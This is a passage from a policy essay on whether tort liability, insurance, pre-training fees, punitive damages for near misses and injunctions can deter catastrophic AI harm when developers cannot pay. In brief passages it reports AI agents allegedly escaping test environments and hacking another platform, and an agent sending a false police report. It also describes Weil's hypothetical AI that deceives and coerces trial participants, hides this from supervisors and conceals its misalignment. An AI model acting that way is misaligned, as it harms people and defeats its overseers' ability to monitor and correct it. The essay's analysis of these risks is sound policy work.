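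Trout also expects insurance to correct developers' overconfidence. The developers that move fastest are likely the ones that most underestimate the danger. A distant lawsuit would not worry them much, but every year they would have to pay a premium set by an outsider.

For the richest developers, the proposal has a problem that was less obvious in 2024. Anthropic now has $131 billion in cash, while Trout's later estimate of what commercial insurers could offer is about $20 billion, and a cap that low would put most of Anthropic's money out of victims' reach. In the earlier illustration of an AI release, a firm that could lose only $20 billion would spend nothing on safety and leave the chance of catastrophe at 2%, whereas a firm that could lose $130 billion would lower it to 1.5%. A cap higher than what Anthropic owns would avoid this, but insurers can't currently cover one. If the cap were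 $200 billion, for example, insurance and Anthropic's cash together would cover only about $150 billion of it.

The regime therefore suits start-ups better than leading developers. It would compensate victims up to the cap, or less if the insurers and the developer could not pay that much, and would deter harm up to about the same point. Insurers might prevent some larger disasters by inspecting developers, as nuclear insurers' engineers inspect reactors. Trout addresses uninsurable risks in a separate proposal and does not claim that this regime would work for them.

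### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until its money ran out, and the other leading developers would then cover the rest. Riskier developers would pay a larger share. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty funds in the United States. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims.

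Suppose developer A has $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $60 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would remove the risk. A can lose no more than its $10 billion, which makes its expected loss only $100 million a year, so it does not buy the safeguard. The remaining expected harm, $500 million a year, falls on the public.

If two richer rivals, B and C, had to share the $50 billion that A can't pay, each would expect to lose $250 million a year because of A. Together they could pay for A's safeguard and still save $200 million a year. They might instead refuse to do business with A until it behaved better, or share their own safety tools with it for free. All the extra deterrence would come from B and C, because A would still lose only its $10 billion and its own incentive wouldn't change.

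It would be weaker if B and C each waited for the other to act. Neither would pay $300 million alone to save $250 million, and both would like the other to do the tedious work of watching A. If ten companies shared the cost, each would save only $50 million a year and would have even less reason to act.

The nuclear industry gives some reason to hope that firms can monitor one another. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reports that commentators have found it very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them on to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* notes that many of the largest American law firms insure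 one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients. But utilities that sell power in different regions risk little by letting an inspector see how their plants work, while AI developers would worry about exposing unreleased models, as they would in Trout's mutual.

Developers that cooperate on safety can also collude against customers. If B and C persuaded A to delay a model for six months, the public might be safer, but B and C would also avoid competition from that model for six months. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines the antitrust problems with such agreements, which might limit output, divide up markets or share sensitive information. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal already but would add an antitrust exemption to the law to remove doubt. A broad exemption would make it difficult to stop sham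 agreements.

Small companies would be the most likely to be excluded. A start-up with little money would leave the most damages unpaid after an accident, so its rivals would have a good reason to want it out of the market and a respectable excuse for pushing it out. They could agree to require audits that only a large company could afford. The start-up would also have to share liability for its giant competitors' accidents, which might be enough to deter investors.

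The way the scheme divides costs among developers is also a weakness. Friedman suggests measuring risk with a formula that includes computing power, model size and AI revenue. A developer could lower its share by staying small, but not by taking more care, such as by testing its systems more thoroughly. This is similar to the arrangement that did little for safety in Dubin and Rothwell's model. A formula that counted proven precautions would work better, though it could be hard to agree on which ones to count.

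Friedman is also unsure that a developer should always have to lose everything before the others pay. The company might be close to a discovery that would make AI safer, or its staff and technology might end up with somebody worse. The others could then pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. This exception is risky because every large developer could claim to be indispensable, and a developer that expected its rivals to bail it out would have less to fear from an accident.

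The industry's total wealth limits how large a harm this scheme could pay for. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral together have at most about $600 billion in cash and securities. That would cover almost five disasters as costly as Hurricane Katrina, but only about 4% of the cost of a million deaths. The companies could raise more by selling assets or borrowing, though a catastrophe might scare investors away from all of them at once. Within these limits, the scheme would compensate victims and deter harm. It would do nothing about a harm that left no court to bill the companies, and it would rarely apply if victims could not prove that the original developer was liable.

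### Paying for the risk in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that any company wanting to train a model above a certain size should have to pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would indemnify the company, promising to pay its liabilities if the model caused a disaster. The fee would depend on how likely a disaster was and how much harm it would do.

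A developer can afford such a fee even if it could never pay for the disaster. In the earlier illustration, the firm with $130 billion would take efficient care if it were charged a fee equal to the expected harm, which falls as the firm takes more care. Full insurance would have the same effect if the insurer could observe the firm's care. The fee would be about $2.0 billion whether the possible harm was $2,000 billion or $20,000 billion, because the firm would spend more on safety against the larger harm and so make it less likely. Because the firm pays the expected harm rather than the actual harm, its limited assets no longer weaken its incentive to take care.

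The government collects the fee before any disaster, so the fee would work just as well if the disaster left nobody alive to sue. None of the other schemes could deter a harm too large for any court to remedy.

The scheme's effect then depends on how well the government estimates the risk. If the government believed that the risk was a tenth of its true size, the firm in the illustration would take only as much care as if its liability were capped at $200 billion, a tenth of the harm, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1% instead of 0.1%. The government finds it hard to make a good estimate because the people who know most about a model work for the company that will have to pay.

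Trout would therefore survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them according to a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The psychologist Dražen Prelec published the rule in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Apart from a further reward for good predictions, the score for an answer is:

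log(share of experts who gave the answer ÷ average share that experts predicted)

The average here is a geometric mean. To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the question is whether a planned training run is dangerous, and both answers seem equally likely at first. If the run is dangerous, 60% of experts will have seen something alarming, compared with only 20% if it is safe. An expert who has seen something alarming now thinks there is a 75% chance that the run is dangerous, and predicts that half of all experts have seen something alarming. An expert who hasn't seen anything alarming thinks the chance is 33%, and predicts that a third of experts have.

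If the others answer honestly, the alarmed expert can expect a score of 0.11 for calling the run dangerous and −0.19 for calling it safe. The expert who has seen nothing can expect 0.05 for calling it safe and −0.28 for calling it dangerous. Both do best by telling the truth. People who have seen evidence of danger reasonably suspect that others have seen it too, so they expect their answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

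A developer has a reason to lie, however. If honest answers would raise its fee by $1 billion, a survey payment of a few thousand dollars won't persuade it to give them. Trout suggests making the payments much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers could still raise its rivals' fees, which would discourage developers from colluding to understate the risk but might tempt them to exaggerate it. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. Under this rule, answering honestly is a respondent's best strategy only if it expects most of the others to be honest.

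A deeper problem is that the rule never compares the experts' answers with what happens. The government can therefore use it without waiting for a catastrophe to see who was right, but experts who are honestly mistaken still get paid, and nothing corrects them. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of the respondents said 25% or more. Even if a scoring rule showed that they all meant what they said, the government would not know which of them to believe. Heyes's objection to the nuclear estimates applies here too, because no method can extract the risk from experts if nobody knows it.

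The fee must also depend on what each developer does. The government used to set its fee for indemnifying nuclear operators by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout criticises this because operators could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The scale of fees would stay fixed between surveys, perhaps for a year. Two developers that used the same effective compute would then pay the same fee, even if only one of them tested its model properly. Trout does mention calculating individual fees, and the incentive to take care depends almost entirely on doing that well.

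Trout would use some of the money for safety research that all developers could share. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects that more of them supported. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. A company could cheat by posing as several.

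Because the fees would be spent on research, they would not build up into a fund for victims. Compensation would depend on what the government could tax or borrow after the disaster, which could be much more than any private company could pay but would still be limited. Trout accepts that governments are judgment-proof too if the harm is existential. In that case the indemnity is worthless, and only the fee has any effect. For smaller disasters, Trout argues that a government is likely to end up helping the victims or rescuing the company whatever it has promised, as Japan did after Fukushima, so it may as well charge for the risk beforehand.

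The US Department of Transportation values a life at $13.7 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost about $110,000 trillion, so a fee covering a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $110 billion for a single training run, which is most of Anthropic's cash. At one in ten million, the fee would be $11 billion, which Anthropic could easily pay, but no one could reliably tell the two risks apart with a survey. A developer might well be unable to pay the higher fee. Because the fee is due before training, that would stop it from training the model, whereas a company that can't pay damages leaves its victims with the loss.

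## Legal argument: harms that leave no plaintiff, court or payout

Damages are paid after the harm, unlike a fee due before training. To get them, a victim needs a legal claim, evidence, a court, a way to collect, and money that still has value. The developer's wealth affects only how much there is to collect, so it doesn't help a victim who lacks any of these.

### Where a lawsuit breaks down

A claim for a death belongs mainly to the surviving relatives, and most American states award nothing for the dead person's own loss of enjoyment of life. A disaster that kills a million people by wiping out whole towns leaves far fewer people who can sue than one that kills one person in each of a million families. A government can sue on the victims' behalf, as India's did after Bhopal, but human extinction would leave no relatives or government to bring a claim.

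Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) describes them as a population that cannot advocate for itself, and people who are never born cannot sue. If those lost lives count as harm, most of the harm would have no claimant even if a court survived.

How much evidence a disaster leaves depends less on its size than on how it happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began a lawsuit against five AI developers, describes an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, allegedly escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice, but it could still investigate. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus might leave no such evidence. Years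 after Covid-19 had killed at least seven million people, governments and scientists were still arguing about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

Courts would fail completely only if the state collapsed, but a legislature can take cases away from them after a much smaller disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Within eleven days Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund, which paid victims about $7 billion. Congress might have even more reason to protect an AI developer if the economy depended on that developer's systems. A collapse can also be temporary. The Allies closed Germany's courts in 1945 and began reopening them within months, so a claim could survive such a breakdown if the records and the defendant also survived.

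Somebody must then find and seize the defendant's assets. Bhopal's victims struggled to do this because most of Union Carbide's assets were in another country. Enforcement could also fail even without mass deaths if a developer, or an AI system that no one controlled, became powerful enough to ignore the government.

Finally, money can lose its value while the courts stay open. A German court award of one million marks was worth about $240,000 in early 1914 and less than a millionth of a dollar in November 1923. An AI developer's wealth could disappear faster, because most of a valuation like Anthropic's $965 billion reflects expected profits from customers whom the disaster might ruin.

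These steps can be added to the earlier model. If p is the chance of the disaster and q is the chance that victims get through every step, a developer with assets y expects to pay

p · q · min(y, L)

for a harm of L. If q is one half, a court can restore the incentive by doubling the damages, provided that the developer can pay them. If q is zero, no increase in damages, assets or insurance changes the result. Giving a developer $500 billion instead of $50 billion would multiply its expected payment for a $500 billion disaster by ten. For extinction the expected payment would be zero either way.

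Liability can even discourage a precaution against extinction. Suppose a safeguard would turn a 0.1% chance of extinction into a 0.1% chance of a survivable disaster costing $100 billion. The safeguard would add $100 million to the developer's expected damages, because victims of the disaster could sue. No sane executive would reject the safeguard for that reason, but the motive for installing it would have to be something other than avoiding damages.

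### Developers would die too

The obvious motive for developers to avoid causing extinction is their own survival. Suppose ten people decide whether to release an AI system, and each values their own survival at $1 billion. Extinction would cost $110,000 trillion at the US government's value of a life, and the ten together would bear about one eleven-millionth of that.

That tiny share is still everything they have, so the fear of losing it would stop some gambles. If a release would add $100 million to a founder's fortune, a completely selfish founder who valued survival at $1 billion would accept up to a 10% chance of extinction. If the same release would bring the world $10 trillion in benefits, the world should accept at most about a one in 11,000 chance. A founder deterred only by fear of death would therefore accept risks up to about 1,100 times too large.

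Even a little concern for other people greatly lowers the risk the founder would accept, because there are so many of them. If the founder valued each stranger's life at $1, the acceptable risk would fall from 10% to about 1.1%. At $100 a life, it would fall to about one in 8,000, close to the right level for the world. Hardly anyone values a stranger's life at less than $100, and participants in the laboratory experiments paid for safety even when they owed nothing. Reckless development is therefore hard to explain by selfishness alone.

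Mistaken optimism is a better explanation. A founder who would refuse a one-in-8,000 risk will still release a dangerous system if they think the risk is one in a million. Having several developers makes this worse, because the most optimistic one can release the system even if the others refuse to. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will release it.

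But some of the people in charge are not optimists. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These remarks were about AI in general, and "really badly" need not mean extinction. An executive can hold such views and still believe that their own company improves the outcome.

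Competition makes that belief convenient. A founder who thinks a rival's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and their own 4%, may feel obliged to build theirs first. In Tan's model of a race, the shared loss does not affect what each player decides alone, but it matters if they can all hold back together. Frightened developers should therefore be more willing to accept a limit that also binds their rivals than to stop alone. This fits Swenson's report that some chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up.

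Developers who act together also face legal risk. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The developers' fear of dying is a real safeguard, but it works only if their beliefs are accurate and there is some way to restrain all of them at once.

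### When small precautions stop large disasters

Ordinary liability for smaller harms might still reduce the risk of extinction if the same precautions guard against both. Better containment, for example, might have prevented the escape in July 2026 and might prevent a much worse one. Security against model theft might also prevent both smaller and larger harms. Developers who take such precautions because they fear a lawsuit over the smaller harm would also be protecting against the larger one, as may have happened with the Texas drillers.

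The overlap is smaller when a catastrophe has a different cause. Training a chatbot to respond well to suicidal teenagers does nothing to stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers to injure and so attracts few ordinary lawsuits, even if the company is using it to design a more powerful successor.

A system that hides its aims is an even harder case for liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and conceals this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. Weil points out that the harm could have been much greater if the system had hidden its misalignment until it could pursue a more ambitious goal. A developer that corrected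 only the failures it could see might be left with a system that behaved well until the stakes were high.

Suppose a developer expects $500 million a year in ordinary claims. Monitoring its agents would cost $100 million and prevent $400 million of those claims, so the developer would pay for it. The monitoring might also halve the risk of catastrophe. Research on detecting hidden aims would cost another $100 million and remove most of the remaining catastrophic risk, but it would prevent only $10 million of ordinary claims, so lawsuits would not motivate the developer to fund it. The argument's fifth premise, that care against payable harms is not enough, can therefore be true even when precautions against ordinary and catastrophic harms overlap considerably.

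### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil agrees that no court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, and proposes collecting them earlier, while the developer can still pay. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a system could have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose that 100 participants in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million. A developer that foresaw such awards would have a financial reason to avoid risks for which it could never be sued directly.

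The example leaves out the chance that the smaller accident won't happen. Before releasing the system, the developer discounts the $2 billion by that chance. To make the developer expect to pay $2 billion, the court must divide that amount by the chance of the accident. The last column compares the result with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed ($ billion) | Share that Anthropic's cash could cover |
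|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | All |
| 10% | 20 | All |
| 1% | 200 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 7% |

The developer is judgment-proof again once warnings become rare. If a catastrophe would come with no warning at all, courts have no smaller case in which to charge the developer for that risk. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly in that situation and that other policies might then be needed, but sees no strong reason to expect a catastrophe without warning. The many small incidents that AI agents have already caused offer some recent support for this view. They show that some kinds of failure give warning, though a system that was waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would not.

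A company's assets also limit how much extinction risk it can be made to pay for. If there is a 10% chance of a revealing accident, a company with $131 billion can expect to pay at most $13.1 billion, which equals the expected harm from about a one-in-8-million chance of extinction. If the risk were any larger, the developer's expected payment would be less than the expected harm. An expected loss of $13 billion would still make most companies much more careful than if they paid nothing for extinction risk.

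A second objection is that companies might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small harms might do much less to prevent catastrophes, but again doubts that this is likely. The proposal would strengthen the incentive to focus on small accidents, because a $10 million accident would now cost the company billions. A court could weaken that incentive by awarding the extra money only when preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. It would then have to decide how far the two sets of precautions overlap, which safety researchers may not know.

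American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. The $2 billion award in the drug trial would also be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. At nine times, the jury could add $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

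In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a far greater loss. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) barred juries from punishing a company for harming people who were not parties to the case, a rule that would exclude harm to nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe.

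Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that some precedents allow high multiples. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so because a state cannot override a constitutional limit by passing a law. A legislature might do better to make the charge a civil penalty paid to the state, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

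The award also depends on the 0.2% estimate. A jury that put the chance at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil answers that every policy against AI risk depends on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. That is an advantage when the failure reveals a lot, as in the drug trial, but two juries could still reach very different figures on the same evidence, and developers would have to plan for both.

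### Asking a court to stop development

A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before the harm occurs. The order does not depend on the defendant's wealth, and executives who knowingly disobey it can go to jail for contempt of court.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting research into more capable ones. By 13 November no defendant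 had filed a response and no court had ruled, Bot Mutiny reported.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs win an injunction but not damages. The complaint alleges the companies' conduct is unlawful partly because it creates a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or property of the community. It cites future danger as well as recent incidents, including one in which an AI agent allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

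The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. This law requires them to have lost money or property, and they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so their claim to standing is serious.

Federal courts can be less receptive, because plaintiffs must show an injury particular to them, which is hard to do when a danger threatens everyone. Hunt sued OpenAI in Hawaii and asked the court to bar its products from the state. He argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, according to a summary of *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on the legal research site Midpage. The judge found that he lacked standing, but allowed him to revise four of his five claims by October 2025.

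In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls this the "most extreme application for a preliminary injunction" in the world, and observes that the best evidence would be inside the black hole. The court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2010. The appeals court found no credible threat and noted that an order against the American government would not stop the European collider.

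The scientific case for safety in that dispute was less settled than it appeared. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. The case for safety later changed, and the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that scientists could not rule out the danger. A judge without training in physics would have had to choose between the experts.

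Courts ask for evidence that a threat of extinction is credible because they cannot simply multiply its probability by the harm. If they did, even a one-in-a-million chance would justify stopping nearly any project that someone theorized could cause extinction.

On this point the San Francisco plaintiffs have a better case than the collider's opponents. The physicists who ran the collider said it was safe, while the heads of the AI companies have said their technology could be catastrophic, and the companies' AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. But the plaintiffs still have to connect those general warnings to the next models the companies plan to build. An injunction would also leave developers in China and elsewhere free to continue, and the judge would need a way to tell which systems are more capable than those of November 2026. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI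 Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers were sceptical of suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Building cases on executives' warnings could also leave the public knowing less about the risk of extinction. If candid remarks help to win an injunction, company lawyers will tell executives to stop making them.

State governments may have more success because they do not have to show the same kind of injury. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged help to school shooters. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*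 (2026).

After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the lawsuit contributed to the pause, because the company had also just had a series of serious incidents. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI for allegedly coaching users to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal. They want financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. The states are using harms that have already happened to seek protection from much larger ones. Like Weil's proposal, this approach depends on the small harms coming first, but it does not require a jury to put a price on the catastrophe.

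### Punishing the people in charge

Florida's lawsuit also names Altman as a defendant. The state's Attorney General alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment in Florida. Like Kentucky's claim against Character.AI's founders, this claim does not depend on piercing the corporate veil. Claims against chief executives can still fail. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed music publishers' copyright claims against Anthropic and Amodei, though the publishers may try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

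Managers are judgment-proof too, at much smaller liabilities than their companies. Suppose a manager owns $20 million and will receive a $1 million bonus for releasing a model on time. The bonus is worth taking if the chance of losing everything to a lawsuit is below 5%, however much harm the model might do. Companies also commonly insure their managers or promise to pay their liabilities, which puts the cost back on the company.

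Unlike damages, prison cannot be insured against, and it threatens a poor manager as much as a rich one. But the threat has been weak in practice. Of the four large corporate disasters, only Bhopal led to prison sentences, and those were short. Delay and shared decisions make it hard to prove who was responsible for what.

No court could punish anyone after extinction, so criminal law would have to punish the creation of the risk. American states already have laws against recklessly endangering others, and prosecutors can use some of them before anyone gets hurt. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer, reports that the bar for such cases appears quite high because American law leaves little room for speculation about what might kill people. It contrasts this with Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that had already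 killed two people.

A more specific offence would be easier to prove. If the law made it a crime to train a powerful model without a licence, or to lie to a safety inspector, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the executive did it, not that the model might have ended the world. But somebody would first have to write the licensing rules and judge which models were safe enough to license.

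### Liability as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and his co-authors think liability should play this kind of supporting role. They value it for the harms that courts can handle, and would use it mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Liability doesn't have to prevent extinction to be useful in this role. If a developer carelessly lets a worm escape, liability can compensate the owners of the damaged computers even if no regulator had thought of worms. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, from which regulators and other developers may learn.

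Their doubts about relying on it more heavily are practical. Courts develop new rules more slowly than AI advances, and overconfident developers may ignore a threat they think will never materialise. Weil answers that legislatures could settle the liability rules in advance and require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could then proceed only if an insurer accepted the risk or investors put up enough money to replace the insurance.

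The main disagreement is about who knows how to make AI safe. Weil argues that regulators can enforce established precautions but can't easily make companies look for better ones, whereas a developer that expects to pay for the risk will keep looking. In Weil's view, no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level could guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable systems.

This is a good argument against complacent regulation, but it is also a problem for liability. If no known precaution works, a developer can reduce the risk only by waiting, and a developer that waits loses ground to competitors. Weil recognises that liability may not be enough here, and suggests that antitrust exemptions and international agreements could slow a race. For example, the United States and China might agree to enforce each other's damages awards.

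Some contributions to a catastrophe would escape liability even if courts worked perfectly. Weil imagines that Meta openly releases a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a dangerous system that causes an accident. Meta contributed to the accident, but no court would plausibly hold it liable for OpenAI's haste, so Weil would consider regulating such releases directly. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would go further and regulate the most powerful models in general. Such rules could stop a dangerous system that gives no warning, if the regulator recognised the danger before the developer trained or released the system.

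## Laws and bills: whether they deal with developers' inability to pay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the US government to help them coordinate, but the Trump administration declined. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

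### The case for liability instead of new rules

Bessent argues that the people who control a risk should answer for it. In an interview that Pringle quotes, he said the developers "can slow down any time they want to". If the government took over responsibility, the companies would keep the profits and the public would bear the losses. He applied the same reasoning when he blamed OpenAI's management for the escape of its agents in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reported that Bessent also planned to propose a warning system for AI incidents with China, so he does not rely on liability for everything.

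Sacks thinks companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not expect anything in return. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). He also accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

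Under American law, a regulator's approval of a product can shield its maker from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court threw out his claims because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale, and the statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements. If Congress created a similar approval process for AI models and used similar statutory wording, people injured by an approved model might have no claim. Developers would then have less reason to prevent even the harms they could easily pay for.

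Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, gave another reason at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He said companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to regulate them, so Congress should let injured people sue instead. He asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange. IBM's stock market value was then roughly $115 billion, so the threat of a $1 trillion lawsuit would hardly have frightened its shareholders more.

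The case for liability is therefore good when developers can pay for the harm, and much of the disagreement is about how likely larger harms are. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). If he is right, developers will seldom cause more damage than they can pay for. Bessent's position is harder to defend because his example was an extinction-level event, which liability cannot deter whether or not developers are shielded from it.

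### Who asked for what kind of shield

Bessent said the companies had asked the government to take liability "off of our hands". But the best-known request at the time was for an antitrust exemption. 凤凰网 reported that Amodei wanted it so that competitors could discuss slowing down together. The exemption would protect developers from competition law, but somebody injured by an AI system could still sue.

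The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), by the law professor Zephyr Teachout, reports that AI companies have also requested a regulator for AI alone and a federal law that would override state laws. Either could reduce liability, depending on the wording. A federal law that overrode only state reporting rules would leave damages claims in place, but one that overrode every state "requirement" could remove them, as the medical device law did in *Riegel*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement meets a minimum standard.

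An Illinois bill, SB 3444, came much closer to what Bessent described. It would protect the developer of a very expensive model from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to a post by Sora on the Kirupa web forum, Anthropic opposed the bill, which put it at odds with OpenAI.

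The bill's threshold is badly placed, even if investors will not fund a company that one criminal's misuse of its product could bankrupt, which is the usual argument for such a law. Suppose a company with $131 billion in cash carelessly, though not recklessly, releases a model that destroys $900 million of property. It would owe the full amount, but it would owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion. The bill would therefore remove liability for harms between $1 billion and $131 billion, which the company could pay for and has a strong reason to prevent. For a harm of $2 trillion, it would remove a threat of liability that was already too weak. The bill would also discourage developers from containing accidents, because reducing the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million would cost the developer $900 million.

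### Replies to Bessent and Sacks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the 2023 hearing, wants AI companies to be liable but doesn't think liability should replace regulation. He told Hawley that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing laws have gaps because legislators wrote them before modern AI. He also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who pointed out that cars, planes, drugs and finance all have government standards, verification, incident investigations and liability.

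The aviation example is even better than Marcus makes it, because American airlines must also carry insurance, with a minimum of $20 million per large aircraft for harm to people and property outside it. The government inspects the planes, victims can sue, and the insurance provides some money to pay their claims.

Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation. Polluting plants responded to liability when they cut back on precautions after the Supreme Court protected their parent companies, even though other environmental rules stayed in place. His complaint about delay is more convincing, because the Tesla victims were still fighting an appeal seven years after the crash, and developers now replace their models every few months.

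The legal experts in Eastland's report say that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents show how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. A developer that thinks it has a good chance of winning in court will discount the threat of liability even if it has plenty of money.

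Sacks's position is closer to Marcus's than their public argument suggests. Ifeng.com reported that Sacks told Bloomberg he would accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Marcus says Hawley now supports regulation as well as liability. So the main disagreement is over whether the government should be able to stop a model before anyone is hurt.

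### Shavell's four considerations

Economists had studied the choice between liability and regulation long before AI. In 1984, two years before his article on judgment-proof parties, Shavell published "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety". It compares the two on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

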